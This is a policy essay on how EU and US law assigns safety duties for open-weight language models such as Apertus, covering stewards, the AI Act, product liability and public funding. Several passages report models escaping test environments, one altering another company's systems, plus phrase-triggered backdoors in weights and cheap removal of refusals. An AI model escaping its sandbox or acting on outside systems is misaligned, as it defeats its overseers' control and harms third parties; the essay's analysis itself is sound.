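On 27 July 2026 the Commission adopted its final guidance on the Act. The guidance isn't binding, but national authorities will probably follow it. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, open-source software is the responsibility of whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. Contributors who lack that control are not responsible, even if they wrote much of the software. This makes sense because someone who submits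 a correction cannot decide whether the project uses it or when users get it. Under the March draft, having technical permission to change the code does not make a person responsible either.

Some companies sell one edition of a program and give away another that is almost identical. Under the guidance, such a company is the manufacturer of the paid edition and has a steward's duties for the free one. An individual doing the same would have no duties for the free edition. In its draft, the European Commission similarly treats a company as the steward of a component that it writes for its own products, publishes free of charge and keeps maintaining.

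Software that costs nothing can still count as commercial if the publisher uses it to sell other services, or requires users to hand over personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. Public funding does not make software commercial. Under the Act's preamble, how a project paid for its development does not matter, and one of the draft's examples of a steward is a non-profit body funded partly by research grants.

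It is still unclear how much support an organisation must give a project before it takes on the role. The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026) asked the Commission to exempt organisations that give only incidental support, but the final guidance does not.

A manufacturer that builds free software into its product must make sure the component doesn't compromise the product's security, though it doesn't have to make the component itself comply with the Act. The preamble suggests checking the component's history of security updates, searching public databases for known vulnerabilities, and running further tests. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability must tell the maintainers, address it in its own product, and share any fix it has written.

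The duty to share corrections only partly addresses free-riding. A company that fixes its own copy of a library must now share the fix, but it has no obligation to pay the maintainers or to look for flaws that don't affect its own product.

### Can a steward tell a project what to do?

The Eclipse Foundation founded the working group behind the white paper that heise reported on. The group, whose members include Microsoft, Siemens, Red Hat and Bosch, objects that the Cyber Resilience Act misunderstands how foundations work. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, explains that the Act assumes a steward imposes policies on a project. In practice, many projects write their own security policies, and the steward coordinates and provides infrastructure. A foundation also has limited power to make a project comply. It could withdraw the name or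 the servers, but the licence would let the developers carry on elsewhere with the same code.

The wording of Article 24 partly meets this objection. The policy only has to "foster" good practice, and it must take account of the steward's legal and organisational arrangements. A foundation could probably comply by adopting rules a project had already written for itself.

The Commission's three levels of support are the closest thing to an official answer. Rico reports in *Update to the Stewards white paper* that the group has included them in version 2.0 and divided its open questions into resolved and remaining ones. But the levels apply only to reporting, so a foundation that only manages a brand must still have a policy and cooperate with the authorities. In complex cases it may not know which authority to cooperate with, because the first version of the white paper left open how to identify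 the right one.

Another worry is that too few organisations will become stewards. The OSI and the Eclipse and Apache foundations warned the Commission that setting up and running a steward in Europe could be too difficult. In June 2026 the Commission responded with plans for a "stewardship toolkit", a study of a single EU framework for foundations, and a fund to maintain essential components.

### Are weights software?

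The Act applies to products made of hardware or software, and Article 3(4) defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code". According to the European Commission's draft, computer code generally means machine code, the binary instructions that a processor carries out, or source code, the statements that programmers write. A file of weights need not contain either, since a separate program reads the numbers and does the calculations. On this reading, weights are data, and the Act's preamble mentions "software and data" as two things that people share openly.

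The opposing argument is that weights determine what a model does, as instructions do in an ordinary program. The code that runs a language model is short and varies little between models, so nearly everything distinctive about a model's behaviour comes from its weights. The Act also clearly covers some AI products, since Article 12 deals with products that are also high-risk AI systems. Assessing the security of such a product while ignoring the model inside it would make little sense.

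This supports treating weights as part of a finished product, but it doesn't show that a file of weights published separately is a product. That question is unsettled, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer. Orrick notes that the Commission has left the overlap between this Act and the EU's AI Act for possible later guidance.

Taking "software" literally to mean code seems rather odd when applied to file formats for model weights, because only the less safe formats can contain any. Some older formats can carry executable code along with the numbers, which lets an attacker hide a malicious program in a model download. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) describes a format that prevents this.

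A second obstacle for weights is that a steward can only be responsible for free and open-source software, and the Act requires the source code of such software to be openly shared. It is hard to say what the source code of a set of weights would be. The Open Source Initiative does not treat training data as equivalent to source code, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no consensus on whether standard open-source licences can govern weights. The programs that developers publish with a fully open model do not have this problem, so Apertus could have a steward for its training code but not for the model that the code produced.

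### The foundations that work on AI

Open-source foundations have mostly hosted code rather than models. The PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, hosts five software projects for building, training or running models (PyTorch, DeepSpeed, Helion, Ray and vLLM) and the file format Safetensors. The Linux Foundation has also written a licence for models, called OpenMDW, which the chip company NVIDIA has adopted for its Nemotron models and several other families. NVIDIA remains the developer of those models.

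The closest candidate for a steward of model weights is the Open Model Initiative, a project of LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's umbrella body for AI. It aims to develop open models that handle multiple kinds of data, such as text and images, and was still refining its technical priorities when it entered its second phase. No foundation appears to do for a major language model what Apache does for Log4j. The companies, universities and institutes that train the models maintain them for as long as they choose to.

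### The steward's duties applied to Apertus

If weights did count as software, ETH Zurich and EPFL would be plausible stewards of Apertus. They are legal persons, they publish the model and control its releases, and the project has promised regular updates. The licence permits commercial use, and the agreement with Proton suggests that the developers welcome it. Public funding would not disqualify the two universities, and being outside the EU probably wouldn't either, since lawyers expect the American foundations to be covered.

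The gate at Hugging Face was meant to make Apertus safer, but it could leave nobody with duties under the Act. Under the Act, free and open-source software must be freely accessible and usable, and the European Commission's draft excludes source code that a publisher shares only on a "restricted or conditional basis". If the conditions for downloading Apertus disqualified the weights, the model would have no steward, and probably no manufacturer either, because the two institutes don't sell it.

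If Apertus did qualify, its developers could easily meet the duty to have a cybersecurity policy. They could publish an address for reports, name the people who handle them, and explain how corrections reach users. The policy would only have to cover vulnerabilities, which the Act defines as weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. The fault that OnPrem.ai found, in which the model made up another program's reply, might count as one if an attacker could provoke it. An ordinary mistranslation of a migration applicant's papers would not, although it could do the applicant more harm.

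The developers could also cooperate with the authorities fairly easily. They already publish their data, code and training recipes, so they could help an investigator more than most companies could.

The two institutes develop the model themselves, so they would have to report exploited vulnerabilities. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the Commission considers a manufacturer aware of an exploited vulnerability when an initial assessment gives a reasonable degree of certainty. The developers of Apertus would seldom have that certainty, because most attacks would take place on machines they cannot see. The Act also requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability "without permission of the system owner". Someone who retrains a private copy of Apertus to remove its refusals is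 the system owner, so the developers would not have to report it, even if the result were dangerous.

The duty to report severe incidents fits Apertus best. If intruders broke into the developers' systems and altered the weights before release, a threat similar to the xz backdoor, the developers would have to notify the authorities and inform users. They could email users whose addresses were collected at Hugging Face, but not people who got the model from someone else or who use a derivative such as AI Singapore's. The Commission's draft allows a general announcement for these users, which is all Apache could offer Log4j users.

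### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A member of an Apache committee can read what has changed before voting on a release. Andres Freund could trace a half-second delay to particular code in xz. Nobody can read a model's weights this way. Further training may shift billions of numbers slightly, so a reviewer has to run the new version and see how it behaves. Testing can miss a deliberate fault, since someone can train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase, and testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to try it.

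This weakens the rule that contributors are not responsible. Software projects can accept work from strangers because a maintainer can check it, given enough time. Maintainers who accepted altered weights from a stranger would have to trust that person much more. The manufacturer's duty to share corrections also works less well for models. A company that retrained Apertus to remove a fault could send back its new weights, but the developers could not easily combine them with everyone else's changes. The company's retraining examples would probably be more useful to them.

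Models can also take far more resources to repair than software. Log4j's volunteers needed only their own computers and sixteen days to make the first correction. Some faults in models are just as easy to fix, such as the wrong setting in Apertus, and developers can often change a model's behaviour by repeating the last stages of training. But removing something the model learned early, such as a person's private details, may require retraining it from the beginning. Even a successful repair can change unrelated behaviour, so a canton that chose the model because its behaviour stays fixed would have to test it again.

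The cost of training matters for stewardship because it weakens the fallback that open-source users have always had. If a foundation neglects a program, users can copy the code and maintain it themselves. Users of Apertus have the same legal right, and the published data and code give it some practical value, but only an organisation with a supercomputer could repeat the whole training. A steward that has to keep a model viable therefore needs a secure supply of computing power as well as servers and volunteers. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre can provide that computing power, but a foundation that relies on donations probably can't.

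The steward's duties don't cover misuse. Cybersecurity law protects a system and its users from attackers, but when someone misuses an open-weight model, the attacker is often the user and the system is working as designed. A fraudster who uses a private copy of Apertus to write a thousand convincing letters exploits no vulnerability and triggers no duty to report. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but Article 24 doesn't mention it.

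Software foundations have always accepted this limit. Apache also makes one of the most widely used web servers, and hardly anyone thinks the foundation should be responsible for the fraudulent sites that run on it. That seems right because a web server contributes almost nothing to the deception itself, but the argument is less convincing for a model that writes the letters. A steward for models would need at least one duty that Article 24 lacks, which is to consider likely misuse before release, while it can still withhold the weights.

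## What does the law require of those who release, modify or deploy an open model?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires only developers of the most capable models to consider likely misuse before release. Apertus falls below that level, as do probably all the models universities have trained so far. For these models the Act mainly requires paperwork, and developers who release their models openly are exempt from about half of it.

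### What a model's developer must do in the EU

The AI Act distinguishes AI systems, such as a finished translation service, from the general-purpose models inside them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or make images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications). Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data typically takes about that many. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, however much computing its training took.

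The Act's duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Public authorities can be providers, and so can bodies outside the EU that charge nothing. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the Act's text as amended in July 2026, contains four main duties:

- Keep technical documentation, including how the provider trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request.
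- Give companies that build AI systems on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training content.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of open models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, as long as the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because, as the European Commission explains, an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data.

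None of the four duties requires a developer to make a model safer. The documentation must include test results, but the Act sets no standard that an ordinary model's results must meet. The same is true for closed models, so open release removes less protection than the word "exemption" suggests. The main loss is that an open developer can withhold test results that a closed competitor would have to show the authorities. Apertus's developers publish their test results anyway.

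### Does Apertus qualify for the exemption?

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or sets special terms for companies with very large numbers of users, as Meta's Llama licences do. But the Commission is more permissive about safety terms than the Open Source Initiative. A developer may verify users before they download the model, and may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. The acceptable-use policy for Apertus is therefore probably allowed.

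Requiring an email address to download Apertus is more of a problem for the exemption. The Commission treats compulsory collection of personal data as payment unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security. Using the addresses to tell people about a security fix would meet that condition, but using them to remind people to update for data protection might not. If Apertus lost the exemption, its developers would have to compile documentation, most of which they already publish, and appoint an EU representative. That is a small burden, but the rule gives developers a reason not to find out who has their model.

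It is also debatable whether a university releases a model "in the course of a commercial activity", as the Act's definition requires. When the Commission set the threshold of 10²³ operations, it disregarded some models that non-commercial groups had trained only for research. Apertus is harder to describe as a research-only model, because its licence permits commercial use and Proton has built it into a product. Its developers have not relied on the argument that its release was non-commercial, and they published a training summary and a compliance document for the Act with version 1.0.

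When several organisations build a model together, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, but the provider may instead be the consortium. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre would benefit from agreeing in writing who the provider is. The Commission treats whoever developed and uploaded the model as the provider, so Hugging Face does not have that role.

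### Why the relief ends at systemic risk

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will.

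A provider can seek exemption from the duties by arguing that its model is less capable than the computing used to train it suggests, but not by pointing to safeguards, which the Commission counts only as a way of meeting those duties. That seems right for open weights, since anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards.

Lawmakers justified the exemption by citing the transparency of open models and their value for research. Published weights and instructions can replace some of the paperwork about a model, but they don't stop people from using a dangerous capability. The exemption from documentation duties therefore does not cover models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect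 the models and their hardware against intruders.

Developers can test a model before release equally well whether or not they plan to publish its weights. Guarding the weights against theft becomes pointless once they are published, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show compliance, ends that duty then. The Commission also expects providers to keep reducing risks throughout a model's life, but for an open model they have to do nearly all the useful work before release.

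A provider that follows the Code must also put named people in charge of managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. Each role needs staff, money, information and computing power. Large companies usually have a board and departments that can take on these roles. A consortium of universities might have to create such bodies and pay for them after its research grant ends.

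### The calculation for Apertus

A standard approximation for the computing needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the computer uses every weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per weight.

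The technical report on the first Apertus gives 70 billion weights for the larger model and 15 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

This is 63 per cent of the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, and even a total 30 per cent higher, about 8.2 × 10²⁴, would be below the threshold. The same calculation for the version with 8 billion weights gives 7.2 × 10²³, so both versions are large enough to count as general-purpose models.

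The total for Apertus can still grow, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the main training run as work on the same model. If the developers kept training the existing 70 billion weights, the total would reach 10²⁵ after another 8.8 trillion tokens. Computing used to generate training text also counts if that text is not public. Starting from scratch would reset the count, but a project that promises regular updates could become a provider of a model with systemic risk without building a bigger model.

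Some open-weight models are already well above the 10²⁵ training operations at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens, which works out to at least 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The threshold looks dated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, though experts and EU governments had urged it to. A higher threshold would spare public projects whose models are far from the most advanced, but it would also miss some dangerous models, because better training methods get more capability out of the same amount of computing. The Commission could still act on those, because it can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

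### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who changes another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the larger Apertus model, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train it on 5 trillion more tokens. An organisation that adapted the model with a billion tokens would use 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold. The Commission thinks few modifiers currently qualify as providers, and those that do have to document only their own changes.

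A modifier who can't find out or estimate how much computation went into training the original model has to use a lower threshold, which for an ordinary model is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Apertus developers published the figures needed to calculate their model's total, so people who modify it can do about 63 times as much training as the lower threshold allows before they become providers.

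The one-third rule measures how much computing a modifier used, which is a poor guide to danger. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes very little computing, so someone can publish a version of Apertus without its refusals and have none of a provider's duties. Because the rule is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that a small change had significantly increased systemic risk, but a modifier who had relied on the guidelines would have a good counterargument.

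The original developer of a model with systemic risk should probably plan for others to remove its refusals. The Commission excuses developers from foreseeing the effects of very large modifications, which implies that they should foresee small ones, and the removal of refusals is among the easiest to predict.

### Dates and enforcement

In July 2026 the EU postponed several parts of the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley confirms that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates. The table combines the transition deadline in the Commission's guidelines with the amended timetable, which also appears in the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*.

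| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in recruitment or education |
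| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

Apertus 1.0 came out in September 2025, a month too late for the longer transition.

The Commission can now demand information and evaluate models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict access to them. It can order a recall, but this would not reach copies already downloaded. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts software stewards from fines, but the AI Act has no such exemption for non-profit model developers.

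In practice, the Commission will probably concentrate on the largest companies. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the unit that evaluates models.

### Rules for particular uses

The Act's strictest rules for finished systems depend on how those systems are used. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, including foreseeable misuse, and an organisation that uses one must supervise and monitor it. These duties apply even if the system is built on free software.

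Even so, they may not help the migration applicant whose papers a model mistranslates. Ticino is outside the EU, but suppose an office in Italy used Apertus in the same way. The Act classes systems that help officials examine residence applications as high-risk. It makes an exception for preparatory tasks, and its preamble gives translating initial documents as an example. The office's system would probably escape the high-risk rules, although one wrong word could decide an application. Under the amended Act, a provider that relies on the exception must still register its system in an EU database, according to Cooley.

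The new ban on generating intimate material is unusual because it requires even small providers to prevent a specific misuse. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists it as the ninth prohibited practice. It applies to systems made for that purpose and to systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such material because their providers have not taken reasonable precautions. Those precautions must account for workarounds that need no significant technical modification. Providers must also respond when people get around the precautions, but only with measures that are reasonable for the way they distribute the system. The European Union gives open-source releases as an example of what to take into account.

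This seems a sensible compromise. The provider has to deal with the easy tricks before release, but is unlikely to be held responsible if somebody retrains a private copy. However, the ban covers AI systems, so a developer that publishes only weights may argue that it has not supplied one.

### Who pays for injuries

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives an injured person a right to compensation, which the AI Act does not. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

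Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. A delay would affect claimants, because they generally can't rely directly on an EU directive against a private company. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its preamble, putting software in an open repository does not by itself make the supply commercial, and non-profit organisations are normally outside the directive. The directive does apply if the supplier charges a price or requires personal data, with the same exceptions for personal data as in the Cyber Resilience Act.

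The email addresses collected for Apertus could matter more here than under the AI Act. If a court treated them as payment, ETH Zurich and EPFL could face claims from people injured by the model. Whether a file of weights is software would still be disputed, as it is under the Cyber Resilience Act.

A company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. Suppose a manufacturer sells a device that recommends drug doses using one of the medical models based on Apertus. The model gets a dose wrong and a patient is injured. The patient can claim against the manufacturer even though the faulty component was free. The "as is" clause in the Apache licence is no defence, because a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient. EPFL would owe nothing under the directive if it had supplied the model non-commercially, so the manufacturer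 would have nobody upstream to share the cost with.

The arrangement puts liability on a business that chose the model, can test it for the intended use and controls its own copy. The manufacturer also remains liable if it fails to supply safety updates within its control. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to look for faults in Apertus, at least those that affect drug doses.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. The migration applicant would therefore get no compensation under it for a wrongly refused permit, and would have to rely on national law on mistakes by public bodies. The Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue over careless uses of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

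### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating the developers of the largest models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the New York and California rules, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers Illinois's audit requirement.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
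| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Main target | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| Distinctive duties | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | An annual independent audit, from 2028 |

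California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers that train such a model but fall below the revenue threshold must still publish a report on it when they release it, and must report critical safety incidents. New York uses the same computing threshold.

The $500 million test doesn't reliably protect universities. ETH Zurich's income is well over a billion Swiss francs a year, most of it from the Swiss government, and a court might count that income as revenue. The computing threshold keeps Apertus out, since the larger model used about a sixteenth of 10²⁶ operations. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research, but that wording would not cover a public consortium that is not a university.

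Open release doesn't exempt a developer from California's SB 53. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing the weights. The law works less well after release. For example, developers must report unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but this doesn't cover downloads of public weights, because they require no authorisation.

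Under California law, a company that slightly modifies somebody else's frontier model is not a frontier developer, because the law counts the computing the company itself has used. Like the EU's one-third rule, this definition does not cover a person who removes a model's safeguards with little computing.

### The federal review and the September accord

The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

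The accord includes Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open weights, but it places no duty on a university, foundation or foreign developer that has not joined.

Before the accord, the administration had started a voluntary safety review of advanced models. Few details are public, but the review apparently leaves out open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes the omission partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to excuse them from safety testing.

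MacCarthy argues mainly that the ordinary use of a model carries much the same risks whether or not its weights are public. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a mistake in the test setup and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and it would be strange to test that model less carefully just because its weights will be public. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also escaped its test environment, but it did not break into anyone else's systems.

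The usual objection to testing an open model's safeguards is that it is pointless when people can remove them in minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it or training another model on its outputs. This comparison overstates the similarity, because the company running a closed model can detect and block such attempts on its own servers.

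Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards removed, as the Apertus developers did. If the model is too dangerous without them, the developer can still keep the weights private. The case for a review before release is therefore stronger for open models than for closed ones.

MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail its review. Sceptics say that copies would spread around the world within minutes and that a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and US law can reach those companies. Regulating developers and hosts abroad would require international agreements. MacCarthy thinks the US would have more influence over China if all models had to pass the US review to enter the American market.

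A ban would probably work better on larger models, because one that needs a dozen specialised chips is hard to run without a data centre. It would be much less effective for a model the size of Apertus, which fits on a single processor. A review limited to highly capable models would not burden Apertus.

### Where nobody has a duty

For a non-commercial text model below the systemic-risk threshold, neither the AI Act nor the Product Liability Directive requires anyone to repair a fault in the weights. A manufacturer may have to correct its own product, but it can leave the fault in the public weights. Similarly, if someone misuses a private copy, criminal law may punish that person, but nobody else has to look for the misuse or respond to it.

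The table shows what those two laws require, including the high-risk rules that begin in December 2027. It leaves out the Cyber Resilience Act and general national law.

| Actor | Prevent harm | Find and report flaws | Repair | Respond to misuse | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | None | None | None | None | None |
| Developer, below systemic risk | Only under the ban on intimate and child abuse material | None | None | Only under the same ban | Only if the supply is commercial |
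| Developer, with systemic risk | Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Report serious incidents | Reduce risks found later, where possible | Assess likely misuse | Only if the supply is commercial |
| Platform that stores weights | None | None | None | None | Usually none |
| Modifier, below the one-third test | Only under the same ban | None | None | Only under the same ban | Only if the supply is commercial |
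| Company that sells a product using the model | High-risk products only | High-risk products only | High-risk products; other products indirectly, through liability for missing updates | High-risk products and the same ban | Yes, for the kinds of damage the directive covers |
| Public body that uses the model | Supervise high-risk systems | Report serious incidents in high-risk systems | None, but must suspend a high-risk system that appears dangerous | None | Usually none |
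| Private user | None | None | None | None | None |

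## What changes when public money pays for the model?

Neither the AI Act nor the Product Liability Directive gives a model's funder any safety duty, even when the funder is a government. But a government funder can create safety duties by writing them into the grant. Public projects in Switzerland, the EU, the United States and France have concentrated on building models, and their arrangements for looking after them are much less developed.

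### Four publicly funded projects

The ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* announces 20 million Swiss francs for the Swiss AI Initiative from 2025 to 2028. Apertus is the initiative's flagship model but not its only one. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* also lists money from industry and donors. At a rough guess of $2 per processor hour, the 10 million hours from the national supercomputing centre are worth about as much as the ETH Board's grant.

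OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres, is building fully open models for Europe's languages. Its budget is €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. AI Sweden, one of the partners, reported in December 2025 that the project had also received 10 million processor-hours on European supercomputers.

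OMAI, short for Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, is a five-year American project announced in August 2025. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, leads it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million and the chip company NVIDIA $77 million, so slightly more than half the support is private.

More than 1,000 researchers built BLOOM through BigScience, a collaboration coordinated by the company Hugging Face, and released it in July 2022. French public research bodies supplied computing time worth about €3 million.

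| | Apertus | OpenEuroLLM | OMAI | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding | CHF 20 million for the whole initiative, plus over 10 million processor-hours | €20.6 million, plus 10 million processor-hours | $75 million | Computing time worth about €3 million |
| Who answers for the model | ETH Zurich and EPFL | Probably Charles University in Prague, as coordinator, or the consortium | Ai2 | No single legal person |
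| Release terms | Apache 2.0 and an acceptable-use policy | Open data, code and weights | Ai2 normally uses Apache 2.0 and publishes data and code | A licence that bans certain uses |
| Safety work | Data filtering, safety benchmarks, tests of versions without refusals | Safety evaluation is one of its goals | Ai2 publishes safety test results and a free tool for detecting harmful requests | Tests for bias, and a list of unsuitable uses |
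| End of public grant | 2028 | January 2028 | 2030 | 2022 |

### Who answers for the model?

Ai2 is the simplest case, because one non-profit corporation trains, owns and publishes the models. Under standard US grant rules, the government gets a free licence to use what it paid for but doesn't own it.

The Swiss National AI Institute, which runs the Swiss AI Initiative, is a partnership between ETH Zurich and EPFL, so a claim would have to go to the two universities. The institute's *Apertus LLM Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which came with version 1.0, required users to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" both universities against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. If the canton of Ticino mistranslated a migration applicant's papers with that version and the applicant successfully sued ETH Zurich, the canton would owe ETH Zurich the money. A court might not enforce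 the clause, but it is meant to move the cost of the model's faults from the federal institutions that trained it to users such as a canton or the local news outlet Bajour.

OpenEuroLLM's partners must print a notice on their publications that the contents are the "sole responsibility" of the consortium (Ramírez Sánchez, 2025, *Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy*). The notice distances the EU from the contents but doesn't identify which of the 20 partners would have to respond to a complaint about a model. Under the Commission's usual approach, the coordinator, Charles University, would be the provider. The EU's standard grant agreement also rules out claims against the funding authority for damage to third parties, even for gross negligence.

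BLOOM's licence is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience", a group that never became a legal entity. The licence bans a list of harmful uses, but it is unclear who would sue over a breach. It also reserves the right to restrict the model's use remotely, but nobody can do this once the model is on someone else's computer.

### What happens when the grant ends?

OpenEuroLLM's schedule runs for 36 months, with the final models and the evaluation report both due in the last month. If the evaluation finds a serious fault, or a user reports one a month later, the schedule leaves no time to repair it. The Tübingen AI Center's *OpenEuroLLM* expresses the hope that businesses and other interested groups will stay engaged after the project ends, but that hope doesn't make anyone responsible for repairs.

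Apertus is in a better position because its two universities are permanent. Ibrahim reports that version 2.0 is due in 2027, but the ETH Board's current grant ends in 2028.

Some of the maintenance already seems to be falling behind. The 2025 policy promised users a regularly updated file for filtering personal details out of the model's output. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, the download page for the first version, advised users to apply the filter every six months but noted that none was available. It was still unavailable when version 1.5 came out ten months later, so an organisation that needs to stay on the old version has neither the filter nor the cleaner data of later releases.

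Grant rules can favor new work over maintenance. The Swiss AI Initiative gives outside teams computing time through open calls, with large grants lasting a year and small ones six months. EPFL describes the grants' purpose as creating "novel open science artifacts", so a team that wanted to spend half a million processor-hours repairing an existing model would have to present the repair as something new.

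BLOOM had no permanent owner. BigScience released BLOOMZ, a version trained to follow instructions, later in 2022 and has apparently released nothing since. The original weights are still available, but nobody is responsible for correcting them. Ai2 is likely to do better, since it existed for more than a decade before OMAI and has other income. Even so, maintaining OMAI's models after 2030 would be voluntary.

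### The argument for public AI

Tan and colleagues argue that publishing weights was never going to be enough. They want governments to pay for the later stages of a model's life as well as its initial training, and set out four principles:

- Public support: governments fund data, later training, deployment and the computing needed to run models.
- Public access: researchers, local communities and others outside the large companies can use and adapt competitive models.
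- Public accountability: institutions that answer to the public, such as universities, national laboratories and non-profits, host and maintain the models.
- Private commitments: companies promise openness, safety and community control, or governments require them to.

Tan and colleagues argue that open models are often less safe than closed ones because many began as research projects. Testing and monitoring need steady money, which volunteers and poor organisations can't provide. Developers also determine much of a model's safety when they choose its training data, so a host who takes over a finished model can only do so much to make it safer. Tan and colleagues don't measure the difference in safety, but the missing Apertus filter is the kind of problem they describe.

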